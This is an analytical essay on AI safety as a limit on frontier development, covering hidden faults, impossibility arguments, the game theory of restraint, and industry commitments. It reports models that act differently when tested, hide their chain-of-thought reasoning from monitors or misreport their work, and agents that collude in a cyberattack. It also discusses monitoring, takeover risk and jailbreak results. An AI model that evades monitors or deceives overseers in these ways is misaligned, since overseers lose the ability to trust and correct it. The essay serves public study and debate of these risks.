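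Expected damage can rise even as failures become rarer. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the rate of harmful failures halves every year while the damage from a typical failure triples. For the same amount of use, expected damage grows by a factor of 3 × ½ = 1.5 each year. After three years, the models fail an eighth as often, but the expected damage is about 3.4 times as high.

Barak was most encouraged that alignment had kept improving even though he thought developers had arguably passed the point where people could reliably supervise models on a large scale. He attributed this partly to models showing little sign of scheming or collusion, which let developers use some models to monitor others. He warned that if models did begin to scheme, it would be hard even to measure their alignment, because they already understand a good deal about the situations they are in.

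Events since March support him only in part. On OpenAI's test built from the Hugging Face attack, Astra behaved far better than the older GPT-5.6 Sol, which fits the pattern he described. But GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 Astra were both less honest about their work than their predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. Hundreds of agents also cooperated in the attack itself. They were breaking into another company's systems rather than helping each other deceive a monitor, but their cooperation is still uncomfortable for anyone who relies on models not to collude.

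Barak was most pessimistic about society, which he thought was unprepared for AI and doing little to change that. Three years earlier, Aschenbrenner had counted on society to react strongly enough to block unsafe systems. Barak called the lack of preparation perhaps the best argument for a pause, but he thought a pause was impractical and doubted that governments would use the time well.

### Customers punish the failures they can see

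In a comment on Aschenbrenner's essay, a reader objected that companies will solve the safety problems that stop them from selling, and may then fool themselves into thinking their systems are safe when they only appear to be. Leaded petrol stayed on sale for decades for a similar reason. Drivers noticed that their engines ran better, while the harm from the lead was spread across everybody.

Suppose a model has 100 faults, and customers can see 80 of them. Over a year, the developer fixes 90% of the visible faults and 10% of the hidden ones, leaving eight visible and 18 hidden. The total has fallen by 74%, but the hidden share has risen from 20% to 69%. Customers now run into faults much less often, so they trust the model with more important work, where a hidden fault can do more damage.

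Elicit's post suggests which faults companies will neglect. The work it lists as costing more than it will soon earn includes making models robust to situations unlike their training and stopping them from seeking power. A company that cares only about familiar situations has no need to check whether its model would misbehave when some rare signal appears. A model that gathers resources and influence might even be worth more in the short term.

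One reply is that hidden faults often occur alongside visible ones. An agent that would deceive its developers about something important probably also misreports ordinary work, and customers complain about that. Fixing the misreporting may also fix the more dangerous deception. This is plausible if the cause is carelessness or a general habit of dishonesty. It is much less plausible for a model that behaves well because it thinks someone is watching, since more watching would make that model look better without changing it.

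The other reply is that companies have to please more people than their customers. A commenter who defended Aschenbrenner pointed out that his argument depended on governments and the public becoming alarmed, and on tests that could detect misalignment better than a customer can. Employees matter too. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. Amodei says those companies almost always take more interest in the practice after a few recruits do this. Mowshowitz likes the idea but suspects some candidates cite the practice to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead the other companies about what recruits want. He also thinks what Anthropic counts as the top of the race is still "woefully inadequate".

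Investors might also reward caution. Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day it announced its pretraining delay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. But some funds had to buy the shares that day anyway. Investors also can't see hidden faults any better than customers can, so they can at most reward visible caution. Amodei doesn't rely on the market alone, and writes that commercial incentives can also spur a "race to the bottom".

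### A climb to Armageddon

Safety advances make more capability usable. Optimists see this as the great merit of those advances, but in *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, the philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) treat it as the problem. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet above the ground, she asks for chalk, which will help her climb higher but won't stop her falling. A fall from four feet would break a few bones, but one from higher up could kill her, so nobody should give her the chalk.

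Applied to AI, the argument has four premises:

- **Certain failure:** a safety failure will occur.
- **Getting worse:** the more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we expect the world to be.
- **Comparison:** with safety work, we expect AI to be more powerful when it first fails than without it.
- **Common decency:** we shouldn't do what we expect to make things worse.

Together these claims imply that people should not work on AI safety. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne define a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths, so none of the incidents of 2026 would count. They don't object to sterilising surgical instruments or using checklists for aircraft maintenance, because these practices don't make the instruments or the aircraft more dangerous over time. They present the argument as a puzzle in which apparently sound reasoning leads to a highly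 implausible conclusion, but they find it disturbingly hard to refute.

Anyone who believes that safety is the binding constraint on AI has accepted the comparison premise, because if a lack of safety holds capability down, more safety will let it rise. The premise could also be true if safety isn't the binding constraint. In that case capability keeps growing whatever safety researchers do, so if they only postpone the first failure, it will involve a more powerful system.

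A worked example shows how much depends on certain failure. Suppose that without safety work, AI is certain to fail early and do 3 units of harm. With safety work it reaches a higher level, where a failure would do 8 units of harm, but it fails only with probability *p*. Safety work reduces expected harm if

8*p* < 3, or *p* < 0.375

The higher the climb, the more reliable safety work has to be to reduce the expected harm. If failure is still certain, safety work raises the expected harm from 3 to 8. If it halves the chance of failure, the expected harm is 4, which is still worse than the 3 expected without safety work. If it cuts the chance to one in four, the expected harm is 2.

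| Harm from a failure after safety work | Safety work lowers expected harm if the chance of failure is below |
|---|---|
| 4 | 75% |
| 8 | 37.5% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 300 | 1% |

### Three ways out

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne consider three kinds of reply, which they call optimism, mitigation and holism.

Optimists deny that failure is certain. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne answer that making disasters rarer isn't enough, because the longer the wait for the next disaster, the more powerful the AI system will be when it comes. They argue that safety has to improve faster than the danger grows, and they see three obstacles. Safety measures depend on fallible people and devices. Near-perfection is much harder to achieve than destruction, just as hitting the centre of a dartboard is harder than hitting the wall. And even if AI's power to protect grows as fast as its power to harm, a temporary imbalance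 could cause a catastrophe.

The last point is right if the chance of failure stays constant. At 2% a year, the chance of at least one failure in 50 years is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%, and it approaches certainty over a longer period. But if the chance starts at 2% and halves every year, the total can never exceed

2% + 1% + 0.5% + … = 4%

The claim that failure is certain is therefore a prediction about how fast safety improves, and it could be wrong. But a lower chance of failure doesn't always mean less expected harm. If the chance halves each year while the harm from a failure doubles, expected harm stays the same. Barak compared alignment with the stakes in this way, and by his account safety is not yet improving fast enough.

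People who favour mitigation accept that the climber will fall and put a net underneath her. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne reply that undoing damage is usually harder than preventing it, and that deaths can't be undone at all. A net may also change when failures happen. But they concede that handles fixed to the rock would make the climber less likely to fall and give her something to grab on the way down, so she may climb higher and still be safer overall. In the worked example, handles that cut the later harm from 8 to 4 would raise the break-even chance from 37.5% to 75%.

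Much real safety work resembles the handles. OpenAI's system for cutting off a research job within 35 seconds helps prevent failures and limits the damage from those it doesn't prevent. The argument is strongest against work that makes a model seem trustworthy but adds no way to stop the model.

Holists say it is a mistake to look only at the first failure. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne give the example of a terrorist who plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000, when we can save only the village. If we save it, the first successful attack kills 15 times as many people, but saving it is obviously right. They reply to the holists that with AI the later disasters aren't certain, and that an early one might make them less likely.

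We can add this to the worked example. Suppose that after an early failure, the larger one still happens with probability *q*. Without safety work, the expected harm is then 3 + 8*q*, and safety work is better if

8*p* < 3 + 8*q*, or *p* − *q* < 0.375

To justify skipping safety work, an early disaster would have to cut the chance of the later one by at least 37.5 percentage points more than the safety work would. A disaster might do that if it shocked governments into banning the technology, but not if it only led to a few weeks of repairs.

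The Hugging Face attack killed nobody, but OpenAI still paused training and rebuilt its research environments. Developers can evidently learn from failures that kill far fewer than 10,000 people, which weakens the case for letting a large one happen. But OpenAI resumed training within weeks, so there is little evidence to support people who hope a small failure will stop AI progress.

### Does mathematics show that safety can't catch up?

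If safety can never catch up with capability, the optimistic argument fails for a different reason. Developers might still hold back dangerous systems, but they would have to do so forever, and nobody would earn the profits that were supposed to pay for safety research. Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, claims to prove something close to the premise that safety can never catch up.

Yao begins with what he calls the enumeration paradox. We use machine learning because we can't write down all the rules for behaving well in the real world. To teach a model those rules, we would need examples that cover them completely, and to produce such examples we would have to know the rules already. He then gives five results, each of which he considers a barrier in its own right:

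| Yao's claim | The reason he gives |
|---|---|
| Developers can't find a safe model | Safe settings of a network's parameters have zero volume among all possible settings |
| They can't check one | Verifying safety is coNP-complete, a class of problems with no known efficient general solution |
| They can't train one | Learning to avoid a one-in-a-million disaster takes more than a million independent real-world samples |
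| They can't store the rules | Laws, taboos and exceptions contain more information than a network can hold |
| Training makes things worse | Changes that improve capability generally reduce safety |

He assumes that AI systems are flexible enough to behave in almost any way, and that a "safe" system is one that causes no catastrophe on any possible input. He also assumes that more misalignment never means less risk, and that the error rate society tolerates approaches zero as AI becomes more powerful.

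The first and third are reasonable approximations. Requiring safety on every possible input is much stricter than what people ask of aircraft or medicines. Yao defends it by arguing that a capable system with the wrong goals would search for the rare inputs on which its safeguards fail, so we would learn little from its average performance on ordinary cases. That is a good reason to worry about the worst case, but it doesn't show that people will refuse every system that lacks a perfect guarantee, and OpenAI's release decisions suggest that they won't.

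The result about checking is the most credible of the five, since computer scientists know many verification problems that are hard in general. But a problem that is hard in general can be easy in particular cases. Engineers verify some programs by writing them in a form that makes checking easy, and AI developers could try to do the same.

Yao also says the result still holds if we allow a small error rate, provided that rate is below the smallest a faulty system could have. For a system that reads 30 bits, a single bad input out of 2³⁰ gives an error rate of just under one in a billion. Every further bit halves that smallest rate. A modern model reads thousands of words, so a tolerance of one in a billion is far above the range the theorem covers. Yao claims the opposite, that more complex systems fall within that range. A developer could establish an error rate of at most one in a billion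 on typical inputs with about 3 billion error-free runs, which is expensive but not mathematically impossible.

His own experiment fits badly with the claim that safe settings have zero volume. He generated 50,000 simple policies at random, and 186 of them (0.372%) met his safety threshold. If the safe ones had zero volume, we would expect a random sample to contain none. The threshold was looser than the theorem's definition of safety, so the result doesn't strictly contradict the claim, but he presents it as support for the claim.

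The rarity of safe systems among all possible systems is weak evidence that training can't produce one. Networks with random parameters almost never write a grammatical sentence, but trained networks do. One of his calculations also assumes that exactly one behaviour is safe. Four yes-or-no inputs give 16 possible situations, and with two possible responses to each, there are 65,536 possible behaviours. Only one of these is safe if every response has to be right, but half are safe if only one situation requires a particular response.

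The remaining claims depend on how developers build and use their systems. A developer can simulate rare disasters instead of waiting for real ones, and a model can look up a law it hasn't memorised. The claim that training for capability generally harms safety conflicts with the trend Barak describes and with the success of training on human feedback.

Some of Yao's arithmetic is still useful. A system that makes 1,000 decisions a second and fails catastrophically once in a billion decisions will fail about every 11.6 days. Systems need lower error rates as they become more powerful and are used more. Yao lists three options: limit capability, accept risk that nobody can rule out, or find new methods that are safe by design. None of these follows from impossibility alone, and he writes at one point that his results aren't a declaration of impossibility.

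### How long might catching up take?

Safety could be achievable in principle and still take too long. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) thinks the risk of disaster from AI depends on how carefully developers train their models, how well they can see inside them, and whether they hold a model back when something looks wrong. He rejects the idea that this risk is fixed, like the odds on a roll of the dice, and believes developers can make it very small with the right choices.

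Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, agrees that very small risk is a sensible goal but thinks reaching it would take many years of slowdown. He doesn't believe researchers are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI, even with AI's help. If he is right, a real safety limit would make investors wait much longer for each new model than the pauses of 2026 did.

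Barak's view lies between these. He expects alignment to improve over several rounds of experiments that turn more computing power into better honesty, monitoring and obedience, rather than through one clever idea. He thinks AI can help, but that today's models aren't aligned well enough to take over the problem. Nor can the world wait for AI to solve it, because companies will be giving AI increasingly important work in the meantime.

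Altman wrote that evaluations, monitoring and safety cases will make AI development slower than it could be, and that pacing "will be well worth this cost", according to Hindustan Times' *Sam Altman reveals ‘two ways AI progress could go very badly’*. Landymore reports that Altman would also let his proposed limits on superintelligence rise as people's abilities grow.

### Has alignment research sped up AI?

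Some critics think that the field of AI safety has already done a lot to speed up AI progress. People worried about the dangers of AI helped found DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, which now compete to build the most capable models. Training on human feedback began largely as alignment research, and it turned a text predictor into a product people wanted to use. The revenue from such products helps pay for larger models.

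Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne describe a less direct route, in which AI that seems safe attracts funding, and the funding brings dangerous AI sooner. This could happen even if the research didn't help anyone build a better model. Mowshowitz makes a related complaint that Anthropic, by racing towards superintelligence to set an example on safety, encourages its rivals to race as well.

Defenders of safety research point out that the field is small. Suppose ten people work on capability for every one who works on safety. If all the safety researchers moved to capability work, the capability workforce would grow by only 10%, while safety research would stop. So if safety research speeds up capability by accident, the effect ought to be smaller than if those researchers worked on capability directly.

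This calculation treats every researcher's contribution as average, but a single method, such as training on human feedback, can matter more than years of ordinary work. How much such a method sped up progress depends on when somebody else would have found it. Customers wanted models that followed instructions, so commercial researchers had a strong reason to develop something similar. If they would have done so a year later, alignment research brought that advance forward by a year, and it shouldn't get the blame for everything built since.

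The charge that safety work accelerates AI is most convincing when the work makes current products easier to use. It is least convincing for work on problems that appear only in more powerful systems. Companies gain little from that work today, so it is less likely to speed them up, but they are also less likely to pay for it. The safety work that the optimistic argument can rely on is therefore largely the work that critics say accelerates AI.

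### How could we tell who is right?

Better records would settle some of these disagreements. The assessors now working inside OpenAI could compare the faults that customers report with those that only internal audits find. If seeking profit improves safety in general, both kinds should become rarer at similar rates. If the faults customers report disappear while the others persist, customers are mainly paying for the appearance of safety.

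To find out whether safety work reduces total harm or leads developers to take more risk, one would have to see what they do after an advance. Suppose a better monitor halves the number of serious failures per task, and the company responds by giving its agents four times as many tasks. The total number of serious failures then doubles. If the company also gives the agents access to more important systems, the expected harm rises further. Companies prefer to publish failure rates per task, which would show only the improvement.

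Testing whether safety can catch up is easier than Yao's theorems suggest. A developer could run the same monitor on the next generation of models. If it caught 99% of staged attacks by the old model but only 90% by the new one, it would miss ten times as many. The developer could then measure how long it took to get back to 99%. If that took three months and a new generation arrived every two months, monitoring would be falling behind. GPT-6.2 Astra's greater ability to evade chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests is an early sign that this method may be becoming less effective, though other monitors could compensate.

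The charge that alignment research accelerates AI progress is the hardest to settle. A developer could measure the technical contribution of a method that came from alignment research by training small models with and without it and comparing their capabilities. But the comparison wouldn't show how much investment the method attracted, or how soon someone else would have invented it.

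## Can the limit hold when companies and countries compete?

Unlike a shortage of electricity, a lack of safety evidence doesn't force a developer to stop. A developer that chooses to wait may lose customers and its best researchers to a rival that doesn't. Safety can therefore limit the whole industry only if most of the leading companies hold back at about the same time.

### A game with two companies

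Suppose two companies have each built a model that they can't yet show to be safe. Each has to decide whether to wait or proceed, and neither knows what the other will do. If both wait, each gets 3 points of value. If one proceeds alone, it gets 4 by winning customers, and the other gets 1. If both proceed, neither gains an advantage, and their less reliable products earn them 2 each.

Each company scores higher by proceeding, whatever its rival does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival waits, and 2 instead of 1 if the rival proceeds. So both companies proceed and get 2, although both would have preferred the 3 they would get if both waited. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. David Sacks is right that the laboratories can slow down without anyone's approval, but in this game a company that does so scores one point less than if it had proceeded.

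A government could change the result by taking 2 points from any company that proceeds. A company that proceeds would then get 2 points if its rival waits and 0 if its rival also proceeds, compared with 3 and 1 for waiting, so waiting would always be the better choice. Any penalty above 1 point works if companies are certain to be penalized. If the regulator catches only some offenders, a 2-point penalty works only when companies expect to be caught more than half the time.

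Companies can also punish each other, because they meet again with every new model. Suppose each waits for as long as the other does, but proceeds for ever once the other has broken the truce. Breaking it gains a company 1 point once and costs it 1 point in every later round. If each round counts for a fraction *δ* of the one before, the truce holds when

*δ* + *δ*² + *δ*³ + … = *δ* / (1 − *δ*) ≥ 1, or *δ* ≥ ½

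Recursive self-improvement would weaken such a truce. As Luisa Rodriguez of 80,000 Hours explains, a company that pauses for a month today falls about a month behind. If its rival's AI could do all the research, the same pause might put it several months behind, and the gap would keep growing. If this raised the payoff for proceeding alone from 4 to 8, a penalty of 2 would leave 6, twice the 3 that each company gets if both wait.

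### When a catastrophe hurts everyone

The basic game leaves out the harm that a catastrophe would do to the company that waited. Suppose both companies lose 2 points of expected value if either proceeds. The table shows what one company gets in each version of the game.

| Version | The company's choice | If the rival waits | If the rival proceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic game | Wait | 3 | 1 |
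| | Proceed | 4 | 2 |
| Penalty of 2 for proceeding | Wait | 3 | 1 |
| | Proceed | 2 | 0 |
| Shared loss of 2 if anyone proceeds | Wait | 3 | −1 |
| | Proceed | 2 | 0 |

When the loss is shared, each company does best by doing what its rival does. If a company thinks its rival will wait with probability *p*, its average payoff is 4*p* − 1 from waiting and 2*p* from proceeding, so it should wait only if *p* is above one half. Two companies that both want to wait may still proceed because neither trusts the other, so they need reliable information about each other more than a fine.

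Altman and Brockman complain in OpenAI's statement of 30 November that they have to make important safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards".

How much a company fears a catastrophe also matters. If it estimates the shared loss at half a point instead of 2, it faces the prisoner's dilemma again. It may also believe its own model is safer than its rival's, which gives it a reason to proceed first. Neither version includes losses to people outside the two companies.

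### Promises that gave way

Anthropic originally promised more in its Responsible Scaling Policy than it does now. In 2023 the company sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASL) and committed to defining each level before its models reached the one below. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that in May 2025 the company released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections without defining ASL-4 as fully as it had promised. Anthropic replied that it had revised the policy in October 2024 and that the current version contained capability thresholds for ASL-4. That version lacked the detailed warning-sign tests Anthropic had promised in 2023.

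Anthropic made a bigger change in February 2026, when it dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. This is close to what the basic game predicts, because a company with a big lead can pause without losing it.

Anthropic delayed its next model in November, so a weaker promise doesn't rule out restraint. But its public appeals for a slower pace don't bind it. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the company's prospectus says its call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines".

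OpenAI's 2025 clause lets it relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. This resembles the threat in the repeated game. The clause could encourage a rival to be careful if that rival wants OpenAI to stay careful, but a rival that doesn't care can use it to lower the standard for both companies.

The release of GPT-6 Astra shows how a company can proceed without openly breaking a rule. Rodriguez says outside testers found that Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested. When they told it that somebody was reading its chain of thought, it wrote down much less of its reasoning. By her account, these results were why the testers doubted its safety, but OpenAI called Astra the world's most intelligent and aligned model when it came out. If a developer may release a model whenever nobody has shown it to be dangerous, a model that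 hides its behaviour well is easier to release.

Even if OpenAI and Anthropic keep strict standards, other companies may not. In July 2026, testers attacked the safeguards of four frontier models under identical conditions. They failed to break the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but broke those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300 each. In another test, attackers with little skill got past the safeguards of DeepSeek-V4-Pro at least 98% of the time in every field, including chemical and biological weapons. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, so nobody can withdraw a model after finding such a problem.

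Amodei estimates that US companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Many Chinese developers release their models' weights. If that continues, an ability that a careful American company withholds could be available to anyone within about a year, perhaps with hardly any safeguards. Restricting access would still give defenders time to prepare.

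Financial pressure also makes restraint harder. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs forecast that companies will spend more than $7 trillion on scaling AI over five years, money they will have to earn back while competing with each other. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, soon after OpenAI's September pause.

### Amodei's three steps

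Amodei writes in his first pacing essay that he decided to call for a slowdown because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors and because the agents that attacked Hugging Face had pursued their goal like a fanatical group. He worries that in 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet with a network of hijacked computers. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because researchers couldn't have learned much about dangerous behaviour from the weak models of the time, but that today's models would give them plenty to study.

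His plan has three steps:

1. **Embedded evaluators:** each company gives outside evaluators access like an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
2. **Democratic coordination:** companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. **Global coordination:** democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify them.

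Each step addresses a different weakness in the game. Evaluators tell rivals whether a company is really waiting. A common standard removes the advantage of proceeding alone, and a global agreement brings in competitors that an American law can't reach. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Amodei says some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support.

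His second essay proposes a law that would require companies to assess the risks before training an advanced model or using it internally, and would let the government block models it considered unsafe, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work* adds that he wants regulators to be able to stop training as well as deployment.

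The most unusual part is a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a powerful new model to develop its successors. If a company takes four months to build each generation, a 60-day wait stretches the cycle to about six months and slows progress by a third. If AI later cuts the building time to one month, the same wait stretches the cycle to three months and slows progress by two thirds. The limit therefore becomes tighter as self-improvement speeds up. The 14-day wait that Anthropic is trying out would slow progress on the four-month cycle by only about a tenth. The true effects would be smaller, since older models could still help with research.

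Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build the technology first. Congressman Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have instead proposed a bill to ban AI too powerful for people to control. A ban would avoid having to decide when each new model is safe enough, but it would give up the benefits Amodei expects from safe models.

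### How much can evaluators see?

Altman promised in September to match Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators. The agreements OpenAI signed with four outside groups on 16 November fall well short of that commitment.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether monitors would notice | Needs OpenAI to confirm findings based on talks with staff, unless it can establish them independently |
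| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than the survey METR had proposed |
| Transluce | Quality and coverage of alignment tests | About six weeks, and no publication of results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Zvi Mowshowitz considers all four good choices but points out that none of them will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. In Amodei's plan, that check is the evaluators' first task. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired called the agreements a retreat from Altman's pledge. OpenAI says it has to balance deep access with security and confidentiality, and it plans a longer assessment by Transluce in early 2027.

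The agreements could still produce important findings, particularly as METR may choose what to investigate within the training run. But they do little to show OpenAI's rivals whether the company is keeping to a common limit, because an assessor who has studied one training run can't rule out that another run broke the rules. In the game with a fine of 2, companies obey only if they expect the regulator to catch them more than half the time, and evaluators with such narrow access can't come close to that rate.

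### A limit based on perplexity

Pachocki's proposal for common limits needs a number that companies can compare. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Log-perplexity measures how much probability it gave to the tokens that actually came next:

log-perplexity = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*

If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-4's score of 0.91 means it typically gave the right token a probability of about 40% (e^(−0.91)). The probability is 47% at 0.76, the level of the mathematics results, and about 50% at 0.7, where Pachocki expects the next jump to begin.

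A perplexity limit has one advantage over a limit on computing power. Better algorithms let a developer build a stronger model with the same chips, so a computing limit loosens every year. Perplexity measures the result of training, however the developer achieved it.

Mint's *What is perplexity metric* lists the weaknesses that Pachocki himself names. Companies test on different data and divide text into tokens differently, which makes their scores hard to compare. Suppose model A scores 0.8 on tokens that average four bytes, and model B scores 0.9 on tokens that average five. A lower score is better, so model A seems to win. But a fair comparison divides each score by the average token length, which gives 0.20 per byte for A and 0.18 for B, so B is the better predictor.

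Microsoft has shown that companies can solve this problem if they cooperate. It used OpenAI's test data and the same tokens and reported 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model, which puts it close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, suggested measuring per byte when comparing models from companies that use other tokens.

A more serious weakness is that perplexity captures only pretraining. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores despite almost three years of progress between them. Nearly all of that progress came from later training and from reasoning in a chain of thought. A company at the limit could therefore stop pretraining and make its models much more capable in other ways. OpenAI proposes using other evaluations alongside perplexity, but these would help only if they detected most of those gains.

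Some text is impossible to predict, so the lowest possible score is above zero, but nobody knows what it is. If it is 0.6, a fall from 0.76 to 0.70 removes 37.5% of the avoidable error. If it is 0.3, the same fall removes only 13%. Equal drops in perplexity may therefore reflect very different gains in capability, which makes it hard to decide where to set each limit.

Companies would also have to agree on what they must achieve before passing a limit. Pachocki's example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026). The article also cites a Reuters report that he did not specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it. Pachocki expects AI to help with alignment and monitoring, but probably not fast enough to match the possible acceleration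 in pretraining, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits, Warns Of Major Breakthroughs*. If he is right, such a limit could hold companies back for a long time, and they would be increasingly tempted to abandon it.

The published scores are already a useful signal because they gave competitors information that OpenAI would normally keep secret. Anthropic had not published similar scores by the end of November. Mowshowitz thinks securities law may prevent it from doing so until the quiet period after its share sale ends on 14 December.

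### From a voluntary accord to the law

On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord on "superintelligence". The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. In the prisoner's dilemma, an accord without a penalty would not change what companies do. If companies fear a shared catastrophe, this accord could help by making each more confident that the others will wait, but only if the auditors report what they find.

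Some American states have gone further. AI Central reports that California's governor signed two bills in September that created the first state framework for independent AI audits. OpenAI had dropped its opposition to four Californian bills that same week and called for national rules. New York's RAISE Act, which regulates frontier models, takes effect on 1 January 2027. A federal law could override these laws, but Mowshowitz notes that Amodei opposes a broad override.

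Senators have also been drafting a duty of care for frontier developers. Democrats are due to take control of Congress in January 2027, which may make a federal law more likely, but Trump has repeatedly said he won't slow AI down.

Another proposal is a standards body modelled on FINRA, the industry-run organisation that supervises American stockbrokers. Sacks says Amodei and Demis Hassabis support the idea, and that the body would test and approve models before release and report to the government. A body with the power to refuse approval could impose the kind of penalty the accord lacks.

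International agreements offer less support for a limit. After Trump met Xi Jinping in September, the United States and China agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents and on regular talks, Axios reported at the time. The channel might stop either government from mistaking an accident for an attack, but neither accepted a limit on its own AI development.

### Building the brakes

Carlsmith argues for restraint because safety research takes time, even if AI systems do most of it. Opponents could deny that AI will ever threaten humanity's survival. But if they accept that it might, and that only a slowdown would then save us, he says their position in that situation amounts to "our plan is to die". He thinks the case is especially strong for creating the option to slow down, which he calls building the brakes, before anyone knows whether we will need it.

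He is much less sure that brakes would work between countries. Frontier AI depends on large numbers of chips from a specific supply chain, so governments have a way to control it. Research on algorithms is harder to monitor. If better algorithms halve the computing needed for a given result every year, a secret project with a tenth of the chips that a frontier training run uses today could match that run in about 3.3 years. An agreement would therefore work for only a limited time unless inspectors kept finding more of the hidden chips.

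Stopping progress everywhere, which Carlsmith calls red-lighting, is also simpler than deciding when it may continue. To green-light a next step, an international body would have to test models from several countries. He thinks this would be hard unless governments that distrust each other shared algorithms and other secrets.

Restraint could also make the world more dangerous. Carlsmith worries most that it would concentrate power by bringing AI development under one authority, or help authoritarian regimes gain ground. A badly run slowdown could cause a backlash without making anyone safer. It could also create an overhang, a store of unused chips and ideas that produces a sudden jump in AI capabilities when the restraint ends. Lifting the limits gradually would reduce the jump, but only if every country followed the schedule.

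Boaz Barak doubts whether a pause is feasible and whether governments would use it well. These doubts apply less to a developer that delays its own training run, because it needs nobody's agreement and its researchers can start work on the problems at once. Society would need longer to prepare, so a few weeks' delay at one company would hardly help with that.

### Would a slowdown hand the race to China?

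*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) examines the view that a country should race to build AGI because its rivals will. This view assumes that countries can build AGI soon, that whoever controls it first will be able to dominate the others, that national security depends on who that is, and that at least one rival is already racing or soon will be. If all four assumptions hold, racing looks like the better choice whatever the rival does, as in the prisoner's dilemma.

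Supporters of racing add that it would bring the large benefits of AGI sooner, and that alignment researchers need powerful models to study, so slowing capabilities research would slow safety research too. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) quotes Sacks's prediction that China will win if American companies have to queue for approval.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that racing is bad even for the likely winner. They list five kinds of catastrophe, each of which could kill at least 100 million people or do comparable harm:

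- misaligned AI takes over;
- someone uses obedient AI to seize power;
- a country goes to war to stop a rival from building AGI;
- repeated shocks cause society to collapse;
- people gradually hand control to AI systems.

These dangers rest on different assumptions, so doubting one is little reason to dismiss the others. If, for illustration, each of the five had an independent 5% chance of happening, the chance of at least one happening would be 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%.

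They also doubt that the first country with AGI could dominate the rest. They reject the assumption that rivals are bound to race, because one country's behaviour influences another's, but accept that racing might make sense against an opponent who was certain to race. Their disagreement with the racers therefore resembles the game with a shared loss, in which the best choice depends on how likely the rival is to wait. Inspections, agreements and perhaps deterrence could raise that likelihood, while announcing a race would lower it.

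How long the United States could slow down on its own depends on the size of its lead over China. Six weeks is between an eighth and a quarter of the 6 to 12 months that Amodei estimates. But he writes that an extra year or two for alignment research could greatly reduce the risk, and a slowdown that long would use up the whole lead unless China slowed too or export controls lengthened the lead. Without China's participation, his first two steps can provide useful months for research, but probably not the years he hopes for.

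How fast China would catch up is also uncertain. If its developers rely partly on methods that American companies discover, slower American progress would slow them too. If their main constraint is a shortage of chips, an American slowdown would not give them more chips. Either would weaken the case that slowing down favours China, although a well-funded Chinese project with its own new ideas could still overtake American companies.

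### Who would the rules protect?

Critics of mandatory standards say large AI companies want them in order to keep smaller ones out, which economists call regulatory capture. Sacks calls the proposed standards body a "DMV for AI", after the American offices where drivers queue for licences. He argues that it would be independent of the government in name only and that approvals could take years.

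The charge is plausible because the same compliance costs weigh more heavily on a small company than on a large one. If audits, lawyers and evaluators cost $20 million a year, that is 0.04% of revenue for a company with revenue of $50 billion, but 40% for a start-up with $50 million. A law could avoid this by applying only to developers of the most powerful models, but a successful start-up would eventually reach the threshold.

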